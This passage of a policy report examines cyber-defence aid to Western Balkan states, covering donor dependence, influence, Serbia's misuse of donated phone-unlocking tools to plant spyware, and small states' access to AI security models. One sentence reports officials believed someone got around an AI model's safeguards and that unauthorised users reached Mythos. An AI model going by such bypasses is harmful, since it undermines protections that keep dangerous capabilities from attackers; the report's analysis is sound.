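Dependence on donors usually begins with useful tools. A project buys a CERT a vulnerability scanner, a threat intelligence feed and a monitoring system, mostly as yearly subscriptions. When a subscription lapses, the software may stop working, or it may keep running without updates, which can be worse because staff continue to trust it. A scanner that has not received new vulnerability data for six months can report that a server is safe when attackers already know how to break into it. Albania will face this risk whenever the software that the EU bought for it comes up for renewal.

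Equipment lasts longer but still needs maintenance. Firewalls and remote-access devices need security updates, which makers often supply only to customers with a support contract. Attackers look for these devices, so a donated firewall that nobody has paid to maintain can give them a way into the network. The IBM contract included help to "acquire, integrate and maintain" hardware and software (Cooper (2024), in *IBM Books $95M USAID Contract to Boost Cybersecurity Response in Europe, Eurasia*), but the maintenance ended with the contract.

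Project money also pays salaries. Analysts hired on project contracts often earn more than the civil servants they work alongside, and public-sector pay caps can prevent the ministry from keeping them at the same salary. Their jobs end when the project closes unless permanent posts exist by then.

The easiest loss to overlook is the knowledge held by the contractor's consultants, such as why they configured the monitoring system as they did, which official in the energy ministry answers the phone and which weaknesses the last test found. DAI received termination notices for 85 of its 91 main USAID contracts (Devex's *Major USAID for-profit development partner faces 88% loss due to cuts*), so it had little money to pay anyone for an orderly handover. A recipient without copies of its own test results and configuration records may never get them.

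### A worked example: the bill after the donor leaves

A hypothetical national CERT has ten staff, two of them on project contracts. A donor has spent €300,000 on equipment and pays for software and courses. All prices below are assumptions, since no usable figures for CERT salaries or licence fees in the region are public.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year | Who paid during the project |
|---|---|---|---|
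| Eight government staff | €25,000 each | €200,000 | Government |
| Two project analysts | €45,000 each | €90,000 | Donor |
| Software subscriptions | Monitoring, scanning, threat reports | €120,000 | Donor |
| Equipment support | 15% of the purchase price | €45,000 | Donor |
| Equipment replacement | Every five years | €60,000 | Donor, through the first purchase |
| Courses and travel | €3,000 per person | €30,000 | Donor |
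| Total | | €545,000 | Government €200,000, donor €345,000 |

To keep the team as it was, the government has to pay 2.7 times as much as before. It can cut the first-year increase to €285,000 by putting off replacing the equipment, but it would then have to pay for the replacement in year five. Even if the software and equipment cost half as much as assumed, the government's bill would more than double.

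An extra €100,000 from the finance ministry would not cover even the subscriptions. The CERT could instead keep the two analysts on government pay (€50,000) and the equipment under support (€45,000), and replace the lapsed software with free tools. This is probably the best use of the money, because alerts are useless unless someone reads them. But the two analysts would have to accept a 44% pay cut, and they are the staff a bank would most like to hire. Matching their old pay would cost €90,000 and leave too little to keep the equipment under support. Paying all ten staff at the project rate would cost €250,000 a year more than the government previously spent on salaries.

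These are small sums for a state, but the whole increase arrives in one budget and pays for no new service. If the government had taken over another fifth of the donor's share in each year of a five-year project, its bill would have risen by €69,000 a year.

### The argument about dependence

Critics of aid can make a strong case from these mechanisms. A government has little reason to budget for something a donor supplies free. Foreign experts can draft a law and design an agency faster than local officials would, but the local officials learn less. Project salaries drive up pay for the few specialists available. A promise of help within 72 hours might make it easier to postpone spending on backups. On this view, the 2025 cuts only exposed institutions that could never have lasted, and Kosovo's half-built agency is the obvious example.

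The evidence does not support the strongest version of the argument. Ghana's cybersecurity authority grew many times over during years of World Bank support, so aid does not always crowd out a government's own spending. If governments stepped in when aid was withdrawn, there should be signs of it nearly two years after the freeze. No Balkan government seems to have announced that it is paying for what the United States stopped funding, though some may be doing so quietly.

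The usual reply is that small states could never be self-sufficient. Albania needed foreign investigators in 2022, and no team of ten can include experts in every kind of malicious software. But a small state can choose its partners and terms, so it should rely on several partners and set the terms in long-term written agreements. Supporters of the Tallinn Mechanism, a group of governments that has coordinated civilian cyber aid to Ukraine since December 2023, make a similar case. Earlier aid came through separate projects and bilateral deals, and the founders wanted a system that would make aid more predictable (EU Cyber Direct's *From National Initiatives to Regional Impact*).

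Ukraine is the best evidence for relying on several donors. The United States had pledged about half of the Tallinn Mechanism's first €200 million and then withdrew. The other members continued, and Norway and Finland joined. Total commitments reached €241.7 million by November 2025 (Government of Sweden, *Tallinn Mechanism partners commit over 241.7 million euros*, 2025) and €302.6 million by March 2026 (Italian Foreign Ministry, *Statement from 9th Tallinn Mechanism Meeting*, 2026). It is unclear whether these totals still include the American pledge. If they do, the other members' commitments roughly doubled. If not, those commitments roughly tripled.

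The funding gap hurt even Ukraine. In April 2025 the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua (2025) reported that an American organisation had suspended its work on new SOCs with Ukraine's security council. Much of the American money had gone to American firms, and The Record reported doubts that Europeans would want to pay those firms in Washington's place. Donors also have a particular reason to help Ukraine, which is at war with the country that worries them most. Montenegro could not expect a dozen governments to compete to replace a lost project. Companies can withdraw support too, and Ukraine now also relies on OpenAI's pledge of more than $1 billion in subsidised tools and resources (CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (2026)).

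Kosovo lost funding from both of its large partners. The EU had already frozen funding for political reasons in 2023, before the American freeze (Global Voices' *Misinformation and smear attacks follow the freeze of USAID funding* (2025)). Kosovo remained in the EU's regional cyber programme, but two partners are a weak safeguard if both can stop paying over foreign policy. In North Macedonia, Britain and the United States funded the same programme through the same contractor. A second donor offers little protection if its money passes through the first donor's contract, and it is not public whether the British funding continued after the American funding stopped.

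Costa Rica fits neither argument well. It relied heavily on one donor, and the donor stayed because Costa Rica's leaders could get the Secretary of State's attention at the right moment, which a small state cannot plan on.

Written agreements would give recipients only limited protection. Albania and Kosovo were not parties to the five-year IBM contract, and the American government can normally end its contracts at its own convenience. Some minor orders on USAID's termination list specify two weeks' notice. Agreements between governments are harder to drop, but the United States also abandoned a public pledge to Ukraine and its own allies. A recipient might realistically obtain a year's notice, licences paid up beyond the closing date, and copies of every test result and configuration file as the work proceeds. The British reviewer also suggested staggering the end dates of projects, for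 example by making a third of the budget available for reallocation every three years. A recipient could do the same across its donors, so that no two finish in the same year.

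## Does cyber assistance buy influence?

Cyber assistance brings donors closer to the officials they help, and it has made recipients' laws more like the donors' own. There is much weaker evidence that it changes a recipient's foreign policy, its choice of equipment or the attackers it names in public, because donors tend to help governments that already agree with them. Assistance also carries a risk for the donor. Norway paid for phone-unlocking tools to help Serbia's police fight organised crime, and Serbian authorities later used tools of the same make on the phones of journalists and activists.

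### What donors hope to get

Nathaniel Fick, the first American ambassador for cyberspace, was open about the diplomatic purpose of cyber assistance. In January 2025, discussing the team that had just helped Costa Rica, he told The Record that the programme was a "diplomatic tool" that could "prove to partners the value of working with us". He also wanted it to build agreement against those who carry out cyberattacks. His bureau held a workshop for Vietnamese officials on North Korean hacking and supported an undersea cable to Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people. The United States competes with China for influence in both countries.

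Between 2020 and 2024 Congress directed at least $1.6 billion to funding labelled as countering Chinese influence, according to GAO's *Countering China* (2026). One of the projects, worth $2.3 million, helped governments in Asia and the Pacific with cybersecurity strategies, laws and standards. Ordinary capacity building projects do the same work, so a recipient might not know whether its project was meant to counter Chinese influence.

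The EU wants candidate countries to adopt its laws, including NIS2, before they join, and it has a direct interest in the result because a new member's networks connect to those of existing members. US Cyber Command benefits sooner, because its hunt-forward teams keep what they learn about adversaries whatever the host government later does. That may make Cyber Command a more dependable partner than an aid agency, though only for states whose attackers interest Washington. Washington was clearly interested in the Iranian hackers who attacked Albania, but it might not be interested in a gang that steals from a small country's tax office.

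### What China and Russia offer

China mainly offers Serbia equipment. In 2017 the interior ministry and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, agreed on a strategic partnership, and in 2019 officials announced plans for about a thousand cameras in Belgrade with facial recognition software. Huawei also trains Serbian students. Most of this is business and many details remain secret, so it falls outside a strict definition of cyber capacity building. It probably still shapes Serbia's networks more than a foreign workshop does.

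Cameras help the police watch the public, but they don't keep hackers out of a ministry's files. They also give the government another large system to defend. In 2021 and again in 2022, Serbia's government withdrew draft laws that would have allowed facial recognition in public places, after civil society groups objected.

Russian help with the region's cyber defences is hard to find. In 2021 Serbian and Russian security officials agreed to set up a working group against "colour revolutions", their term for mass protests that bring down governments, but the group has little to do with protecting networks. Russia has put more effort into the UN, where it proposed the cybercrime treaty that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The treaty gives governments an alternative to the Budapest Convention.

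Serbia has stronger reasons than technology to stay close to China and Russia. Both refuse to recognise Kosovo, and each can veto a Security Council resolution. Serbia would probably value their support even if it had never bought cameras from Huawei.

### Recipients who bargain

Recipients can benefit from rivalry between donors if they know how to use it. Barmpaliou and Pawlak describe governments that look for alternatives to traditional aid, which often comes with strict conditions and reporting duties. They outline four possible futures, which differ in how much donors disagree about the internet and how badly their projects fit together. In their view, the field is already heading for the worst one, in which rival blocs compete and coordinate poorly. Recipients have several offers for every need, which seems to put them in charge, but they may take whichever pays soonest, while donors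 pick projects to win friends without checking what the country lacks.

A state's choice of supplier can also limit its other sources of help. Barmpaliou and Pawlak note that donors may hesitate to fund projects on networks built with equipment they consider risky. Serbia's purchases from Huawei could make Western donors less willing to help it, but there is no clear sign that they have. The EU included Serbia in Cyber Balkans, and the 2022 attacks on Albania and Montenegro are enough to explain why the EU's emergency projects went elsewhere.

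Fear of Russia also led European donors to redirect substantial resources to Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and the Western Balkans after the 2022 invasion. Barmpaliou and Pawlak argue that such politics widens the gap between "donor darlings" and "orphans". A poor state far from Russia may therefore get less help even if it needs more.

*Cyber Statecraft*, a video by the British security institute RUSI and King's College London, focuses on "middle ground" countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa, which belong firmly to neither bloc. India and Brazil have something to offer in return because they also provide cyber assistance. Serbia is the closest Balkan equivalent because it has accepted help from the EU, Britain, Norway and China. The other five states have less to bargain with. Montenegro, for example, is a NATO member close to joining the EU, so few donors would believe a threat to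 turn to China.

Bargaining also depends on having several donors to choose from. Barmpaliou and Pawlak's paper appeared in February 2025, just as the United States was ending most of its programmes. A recipient that had planned to play the United States off against the EU lost the American option within weeks.

### Has aid changed what governments do?

The clearest changes are in law, where Serbia and two of its neighbours have adopted versions of NIS2 with European help. But the reward was progress towards EU membership, which is worth far more than any cyber project. Adopting the law also did not bring Serbia's foreign policy into line with the EU's. Serbia has supported only about half of the EU's foreign policy positions in recent years and has long refused to join sanctions against Russia, whereas Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia support nearly all of the EU's positions.

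The evidence from equipment choices is mixed. In an agreement signed at the White House in September 2020, Serbia promised to keep "untrusted" suppliers out of its 5G networks, a phrase aimed at Huawei. Huawei opened an innovation centre in Belgrade the same month. North Macedonia and Kosovo signed 5G declarations with the United States that October, but both already relied on Washington for their security.

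Costa Rica is the best example for those who think aid buys influence. In August 2023, five months after the United States promised it $25 million for cybersecurity, its government barred 5G suppliers based in countries outside the Budapest Convention, which excluded Huawei. The timing fits, but Costa Rica had joined the convention years earlier, and it had just been through a ransomware crisis that gave it its own reason to tighten the rules. American diplomats were also lobbying against Huawei in countries that received no cyber aid. The aid may have made the decision easier, but nobody has shown that Costa Rica would have decided differently without it.

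UN votes offer little evidence that cyber assistance gives donors influence. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on the cybercrime treaty that Russia wanted. The United States and the EU's members voted against. Most of the votes in favour came from developing countries, a group in which Western donors had been training police and prosecutors for years. The vote is a weak test, though, because a government could vote for a new treaty to have a say in it and still prefer the existing Budapest Convention.

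Public accusations are better evidence of influence, because accusing a powerful state is risky. Foreign investigators clearly supplied much of the evidence behind Albania's break with Iran, but Albania already belonged to NATO and had its own quarrel with Tehran. Montenegro's officials stopped blaming the Russian state and named a criminal gang just as French and American specialists were arriving. If the helpers wanted an accusation against Moscow, they got the opposite. The most likely effect of technical help was to make accusations more accurate.

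The United States, the donor that spent most openly on influence, cannot say what the spending achieved. GAO counted about 470 US projects to counter Chinese influence, worth $1.2 billion, from the budgets for 2020 to 2023. Officials could not give start and end dates for 129 of them or say how much money they had committed to 155. They collected performance data on individual projects but told GAO that the data did not measure whether a project had countered Chinese influence. Work on a method for judging the projects together began in 2023 and stopped in February 2025 because of the aid freeze. A year later, the State Department did not know whether the work would resume.

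The freeze offers a better test. If aid had been winning agreement, governments that lost it should move away from American positions faster than similar governments that kept it. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. Albania and Kosovo, which lost help under the cancelled IBM contract, have shown no obvious sign of turning to other partners. But American backing for Kosovo's independence and for Albania's defence matters far more to them than a monitoring centre.

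### The phone-extraction tools in Serbia

Donors are more directly responsible for what recipients do with the tools they supply. Between 2017 and 2021 Norway funded a project, worth at least $678,688, to help Serbia's interior ministry fight organised crime and to help Serbia meet the EU's conditions for membership. UNOPS, the UN agency that manages projects and procurement, bought the equipment. It included UFED, a product of the Israeli company Cellebrite that unlocks phones and copies their contents, partly by exploiting vulnerabilities.

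Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) reconstructs the donation from documents obtained through freedom of information requests. In August 2018 the Norwegian embassy stopped the delivery, worried that sensitive data could fall into the wrong hands. UNOPS later explained that the concern was information security at the ministry. The ministry promised to cooperate on that, and UNOPS delivered the equipment in June 2019. The project was also supposed to train and license 30 staff in digital forensics, but the ministry asked UNOPS to cancel that part. Amnesty International could not establish whether anyone had assessed the risk to human rights. The delay seems to have been only about whether outsiders might steal the data, not whether the police might misuse the tool.

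Between November 2023 and November 2024 Amnesty International examined the phones of more than 30 members of Serbian civil society, including Slaviša Milanov, a local journalist. Traffic police stopped Milanov in February 2024 and took him to a station for alcohol and drug tests, which were negative. Two men in plain clothes then asked about his journalism and who financed it, while his phone was elsewhere in the station. Amnesty International found traces of UFED on the phone, along with NoviSpy, a previously unknown spyware program that someone had installed during the questioning. NoviSpy can take screenshots, copy files and switch on the camera and microphone. In November 2024 someone installed it in the same way on the phone of Nikola Ristić, a youth activist.

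In a third case, an activist went to the authorities to report an incident at a civil society organisation and left with spyware on their phone. The spyware copied the activist's contacts and sent private photos to a server controlled by the BIA, Serbia's security and intelligence agency, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The officers seem to have already known the unlock pattern, so the infection may not have required UFED.

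Serbian officials rejected the findings. The interior ministry said it uses forensic tools only as the criminal procedure code allows, and in the same way as other police forces (Telegraf's *Ministry of Interior reacts to Amnesty International report about forensic tools*). The interior minister, Ivica Dačić, called the claims unfounded and an attack on Serbia's security practice (Beta Briefing's *Interior Ministry*, 2024). The BIA dismissed the report as "trivial sensationalism" and said it works within the law (CyberScoop's *Amnesty International exposes Serbian police’s use of spyware on journalists, activists*).

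The ministry's defence is partly convincing in one case. Police showed Ivan Bjelić, an environmental activist, a written order to unlock a phone before they copied its contents. Amnesty International accepts that Serbian law may have allowed this, but considers it illegitimate to use such a tool, and charges of terrorism, against a peaceful protester. The defence does not explain the spyware on the other phones.

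Cellebrite replied that its products neither install malicious software nor carry out live surveillance. This is consistent with Amnesty International's account, in which UFED was used to unlock the phones and NoviSpy to spy on their owners. Norway's foreign ministry called the allegations alarming and said that, if correct, they would be a clear violation of the principles of Norwegian aid. It expected UNOPS to investigate. UNOPS said it had bought the equipment through open international competition and had monitored the project's effects "to the extent feasible". It cited the renewed accreditation of Serbia's forensic laboratories as a sign of success. No findings from an investigation appear to be public.

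The evidence that Serbian authorities misused UFED is strong. The link to Norway's money is less direct, because traces on a phone show which product was used but not which device, and the ministry has been buying its own licences under a four-year contract that began in 2022. But Norway's gift helped set up the ministry's system for examining phones, which the ministry could then extend without asking Norway.

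Serbia kept the tool after the scandal. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reports that on 25 February 2025 Cellebrite stopped "the relevant customers" in Serbia from using its products, but the passage announcing this did not name them. SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia* reports, citing an investigation by Radio Free Europe, that the interior ministry renewed its licences in April, so the suspension either did not cover the ministry or did not last. SHARE, a Serbian digital rights group, adds that Montenegro's police received the same tool with support from the OSCE's local mission. The OSCE therefore has good reason to ask how Montenegro's police use it, though this does not suggest that they misuse it.

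The surveillance also continued. Smalley (2026), in *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware*, reported in September that attackers had targeted at least 14 Serbians since December 2025, including student protesters and a member of parliament. Researchers had confirmed an updated NoviSpy in at least two cases and Pegasus, a far more powerful Israeli spyware program, in one, and were still examining 11 phones. The BIA again denied the accusations. In October, days before the parliamentary election, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab reported that two more opposition figures had been targeted (Satter (2026), in *Two Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, research group says*). No public evidence connects these later attacks to donated equipment, but installing NoviSpy normally requires physical access to an unlocked phone, so phone-unlocking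 tools remain useful to whoever installs it.

AI could make this kind of misuse worse. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of Amnesty International's security laboratory, raised the possibility of police using AI to map a person's connections from the data on a phone. Reading years of messages used to take an officer weeks, which limited how many phones were worth copying.

Serbia reached the top tier of the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index in the same year that officers infected Milanov's phone. The indices give little or no weight to whether a state uses its forensic laboratories against its own citizens.

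### Building accountability alongside capacity

In *Cyber Accountability Building*, Calderaro (2024) argues that donors have focused too much on governments. The paper distinguishes external accountability, in which states answer to one another under shared rules, from domestic accountability, in which a government answers to people at home. The first requires diplomats from every region who can help write the rules. The second includes answering to the companies that run most of the internet and the organisations that represent its users. Calderaro wants more projects that bypass the state and train civil society, local industry and telecommunications companies.

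Calderaro's brief does not test this theoretical argument on any country, and it appeared five months before the Amnesty International report. But the Serbian case supports the argument fairly well. In August 2026 twelve people who had received warnings from Apple went to the SHARE Foundation, which began the investigation and sent phones to laboratories abroad. A donor that paid for forensic skills at such a group would give victims somewhere to go for help, at a small fraction of the cost of police equipment.

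However, direct support gives a hostile government an easy accusation. The BIA already claims that its critics act for foreign intelligence services, and a grant from an embassy would help it make that case. Civil society groups also cannot inspect a police laboratory, but courts, a parliamentary committee or a data protection authority could if the law gave them access. A donor that equips the police should therefore also strengthen the bodies that supervise them.

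Amnesty International similarly argues that Norway could have combined the tools with help to reform Serbia's surveillance law and with regular independent monitoring. A donor could reasonably require training before delivery, and require the police to record a case number and legal authority each time they open a phone. Yearly licences would help because they let a donor stop paying for a tool that the recipient has abused. The donor loses that power once the recipient buys its own licences, as Serbia did, so the supplier has to enforce conditions too.

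Defensive equipment needs some of the same care. A system that records all traffic on a ministry's network can reveal an intruder copying files, but also which official has been writing to a journalist.

### The UN's principles and its permanent forum

States have agreed on how donors should behave. In 2021, the UN's open-ended working group on cybersecurity, in which any member state could take part, adopted principles for capacity building. Under these principles, help should be "politically neutral, transparent, accountable, and without conditions", and it should respect human rights. Recipients should want the help and own the results.

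These aims conflict in a case like Serbia's. A requirement to log every phone search is a condition, but without it a donor has little assurance that the police will respect human rights. The sensible reading is that a donor should not demand political favours in return for help but may set rules for the safe use of what it supplies. Governments that dislike such rules can argue that the text bars them too, and it gives them some support. The EU's help to candidates is also hard to call unconditional, since its purpose is to bring their laws into line with the EU's, but these governments at least chose that condition when they applied for membership.

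In July 2025 states agreed to replace the temporary working group with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start in 2026. One of its two thematic groups deals with capacity building. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so Russia, China or the United States can each block a judgement on its own conduct. It may still be useful for sharing information. Barmpaliou and Pawlak had proposed that the UN create a standard way to report funding for cyber projects, and a forum open to every state matters more now that the United States has left the GFCE. A reporting scheme would be most informative if it also covered commercial security deals. Otherwise it would include a three-day European workshop but omit Huawei's cameras.

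Small states have struggled to be heard in these talks. Calderaro notes that European and North American governments, with notable contributions from China and Iran, did the most to shape the first working group between 2019 and 2021. Statements in the second came from a wider range of countries, after donors had paid for fellowships and training for diplomats. Choosing the teachers also gives donors influence, though diplomats who understand the rules can use them against the governments that funded their training.

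## Can small states get AI tools for defence, and on whose terms?

Small states can probably now get almost any AI security tool they need. But American companies decide who may use the strongest ones, and the American government can cut off access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, most of them American. Since October, government security teams have been able to apply online for a later version, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. No Western Balkan, African or Pacific island government appears to have announced that it has access. It is now harder for a small CERT to act on a model's findings than to get the model.

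### How access widened

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to launch partners such as Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other unnamed organisations, to look for vulnerabilities in their own products and in open-source software, the freely shared code that most products contain. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

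In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An organisation that serves only a small state could hardly reach that number, since all six Western Balkan states together have fewer than 20 million people.

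Access then spread through ordinary products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and that security companies would build the model into their tools. In both cases the customer receives a finished result, such as a suggested patch, and cannot give the model other instructions.

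The largest change for small states came on 6 October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three levels of access for vetted defenders. Defense Access covers responding to incidents, analysing malicious software and checking vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised attempts to break into systems. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the American government. An unvetted CERT analyst who asks Claude to take apart a malicious program may be refused, because Anthropic's public models block most security work.

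In April, OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its cyber tools after identity checks, while about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). It limits its specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders (AppSec Santa, 2026). Google is a Glasswing partner, and its cloud customers can apply for vetted access to Claude.

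### Which governments have the strongest models

Before June, only the American and British governments had access to Mythos Preview, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The Financial Times then reported partners in 14 more countries, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight in western Europe. NATO and ENISA also gained access (Capital Brief). OpenAI offered its own security model to the European Commission, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

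No Western Balkan state is on that list. Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia belong to NATO, but no one has said that NATO's access extends to its members' CERTs. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026), a conference paper, found no African government, operator or university in the programme. Gorsky wrongly dates the programme to autumn 2025 and could check only publicly named members, but the newspaper's list supports this finding.

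Some organisations in these regions may have access without saying so. Anthropic has named few of its roughly 200 Glasswing partners, and the October programme has no public list of members. A small CERT can at least tell others what is available, as ThaiCERT did within days in *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

### Did the head start help anyone else?

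Anthropic held the model back so that defenders could repair widely used software before attackers had similar tools. Mosk tested whether this worked by comparing the Glasswing companies with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Disclosures by the companies with access more than doubled, rising by about 36 vulnerabilities per company per month, and the companies fixed them as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these companies' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies, mostly because fewer were zero-days.

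A ministry in Skopje that runs Microsoft's software gets some of this benefit without access to the AI tools. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited did not change, so the ministry faces about as many dangerous vulnerabilities as before and many more patches. If all thirteen companies in Mosk's group matched the average, they would publish about 470 more vulnerabilities a month. Automatic updates fix many of those, but Mosk could not observe whether users installed patches for the rest.

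The benefit also depends on who made the equipment. Chinese companies' disclosures did not rise as much, and Gorsky cites an estimate that Huawei built 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Independent researchers made up a little of the difference. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Devcore, a Taiwanese security company, worries most about routers, printers and medical devices, whose makers got no head start (Stephens (2026), in *Middle powers in the age of Anthropic’s Mythos*). Small governments tend to keep such devices for a long time.

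Critics object that restricting access to powerful models favours states that already have money, staff and close ties to Washington. In April 2026, Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* described a divide between countries that can evaluate such models and those that cannot. By contrast, the position piece *Will AI resilience protect developing nations* argues that most developing countries cannot adapt to powerful, unsecured models by 2030, so careless release would hurt them most.

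The second argument is stronger on whether to restrict the model at all, because an open release in April would have given it to the people who attack Albania long before most Albanian city halls had patched anything. The critics are more persuasive on who should get access, because a vetted CERT in Pristina is no more likely to misuse the model than a vetted bank in New York. Stephens also reports that a few unauthorised users got into Mythos, which a researcher at RUSI called a "humiliation" for Anthropic.

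### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that the government cited national security. Anthropic said officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and called this a misunderstanding.

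Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all Glasswing partners (Red Hot Cyber). About two weeks later, the government cleared Mythos 5 for selected institutions but kept Fable 5 restricted (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the order on 1 July.

The order probably did little damage, because Fable 5 had been public for barely a week. But a CERT using either model to monitor alerts overnight would have lost that monitoring without warning late on a Friday evening. ICTworks, a site about technology in development work, calls access on such terms "a subscription with a kill switch". Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, during a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

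Anthropic sets conditions too. The October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists factors that may lead it to refuse an applicant: the country's legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the tools and the risk that a government could compel access. It does not say which countries would fail. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or police. These rules are sensible given what Serbian authorities did with phone-unlocking tools, but they could count against a CERT inside an interior ministry, such as one of the two Serbian government teams that DCAF assessed.

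Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires less paperwork than most donor projects. A government team applying for Defense Access needs a paid account, proof of identity and a description of its work. It must also confirm that its staff use two-factor authentication. From 15 December the second factor must resist phishing, which usually means a physical security key for each person. A ten-person CERT could buy these for about €1,000. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access from anyone who breaks its policies.

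Anthropic's approval covers security work on the applicant's own systems, but a national CERT works mostly on other people's. On a literal reading, a CERT would need a second approval to check a hospital's server, because this would be a "managed service" in which the hospital receives only a finished report. Anthropic aims to decide on these requests in about a week, so a CERT that waits for an incident before applying would get its answer far too late.

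### Bargaining for better terms

Chatham House sees two options for middle powers, the countries that can't match the United States or China in AI. They can align with one superpower, offering public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access, or they can coordinate with each other, which Chatham House prefers. It suggests strengthening an existing network on AI risk, whose members include the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan, so that members can share warnings and support cross-border response teams. Governments could also negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, since the companies want their customers' trust and want to avoid a global crisis.

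Alignment has so far produced more access than coordination has. Nearly every country on the Financial Times list is an American ally, but that gave them no protection in June, when the order covered allies too. The best result of coordination is probably ENISA's expected access to Mythos. In June it was set to become the first EU agency with the model, after talks between Anthropic and the EU (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The EU's market of 450 million people helps in such talks. Montenegro has little to bargain with on its own, so its realistic choice is which bloc negotiates for it.

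Abdillahi wants African governments to negotiate through the African Union or a regional body, and argues that the alternatives are weaker. Servers on African soil would not help much, because American export rules apply to the company and its technology wherever the servers are. Chinese models would replace one dependence with another, and homegrown AI could take five to ten years. Abdillahi compares the situation with the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. The EU acted as a bloc and won relief for its members first, and African states benefited later from a deal they had not shaped. But Abdillahi also credits open-source encryption, which made the controls hard to enforce. Small states therefore have a reason to learn to run open models now, without waiting for a joint negotiation to finish.

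Getting access to AI tools and being able to use them are different problems. Jili (2026) raises both in connection with Mythos in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security. Access can appear or vanish in a day, as it did in June, but a team that can judge a model's output takes years to build. Drawing on research in Kenya, Jani (2026) warns in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* that digital sovereignty can sometimes deepen dependence. A national AI centre that relies on foreign chips and a foreign maintenance contract would be one example.

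### What a small CERT can choose from

Much of a CERT's daily work needs no special access to AI models. According to Anthropic's rules, its ordinary models can already sort security alerts and help to patch known vulnerabilities. A small team can therefore choose a tool mainly by its price, who sees the team's data and who can turn the tool off.

| Option | Cost | Skills needed | Data leaving the country | Languages | Who can switch it off |
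|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted account with an AI company | Subscription plus charges for use | An analyst who can direct and check the model | Yes, and the company usually keeps it | Wide, but reliability in small languages is unclear | The company; the American government |
| Commercial security product with AI built in | Yearly licence | Least | Usually, to the supplier's cloud | Often English first | The supplier; its government; whoever stops paying |
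| Open-weight model run locally | Hardware and staff time | Most | None | Varies by model | Nobody abroad |
| Shared regional centre | Split among states or donors | Several experts at the centre, few elsewhere | Yes, to the centre and perhaps an AI company | Local staff can cover the region's | The host, the donors or the AI company |
| An ally's agency | Usually free | Few, except to fix what it finds | Yes, to the ally | Depends on the ally's staff | The ally |

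Commercial products are the easiest to start with, and a government may already own one. Microsoft introduced AI agents for sorting suspicious emails in 2025, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have added similar automation, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*. Like other donated software, these products can lapse when the project ends. They also need access to sensitive systems to be useful, and in May 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that such access makes AI agents more dangerous.

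Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the only option that keeps all data at home and that no foreign government can revoke. The best of them trail the frontier by only months, which is close enough for sorting alerts. A server for the largest can cost several hundred thousand euros, about as much as all the equipment in the ten-person CERT example, but smaller models run on a good workstation. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Abdillahi warns of content controls that reflect state interests. Keeping the machine off the internet prevents leaks but does not correct bad advice from the model. Installing, testing and updating the model would also take up one of a small team's most skilled people.

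The Podgorica centre could run one account for the whole region. Its staff could read suspicious emails in Albanian, Macedonian and Serbian, and six CERTs would not each need their own expert. Under Anthropic's rules this would probably count as a managed service. Trust is the harder problem, because Kosovo is unlikely to send a list of its open vulnerabilities to an office where Serbian officials work, and Serbia would be just as reluctant if Kosovo's officials worked there.

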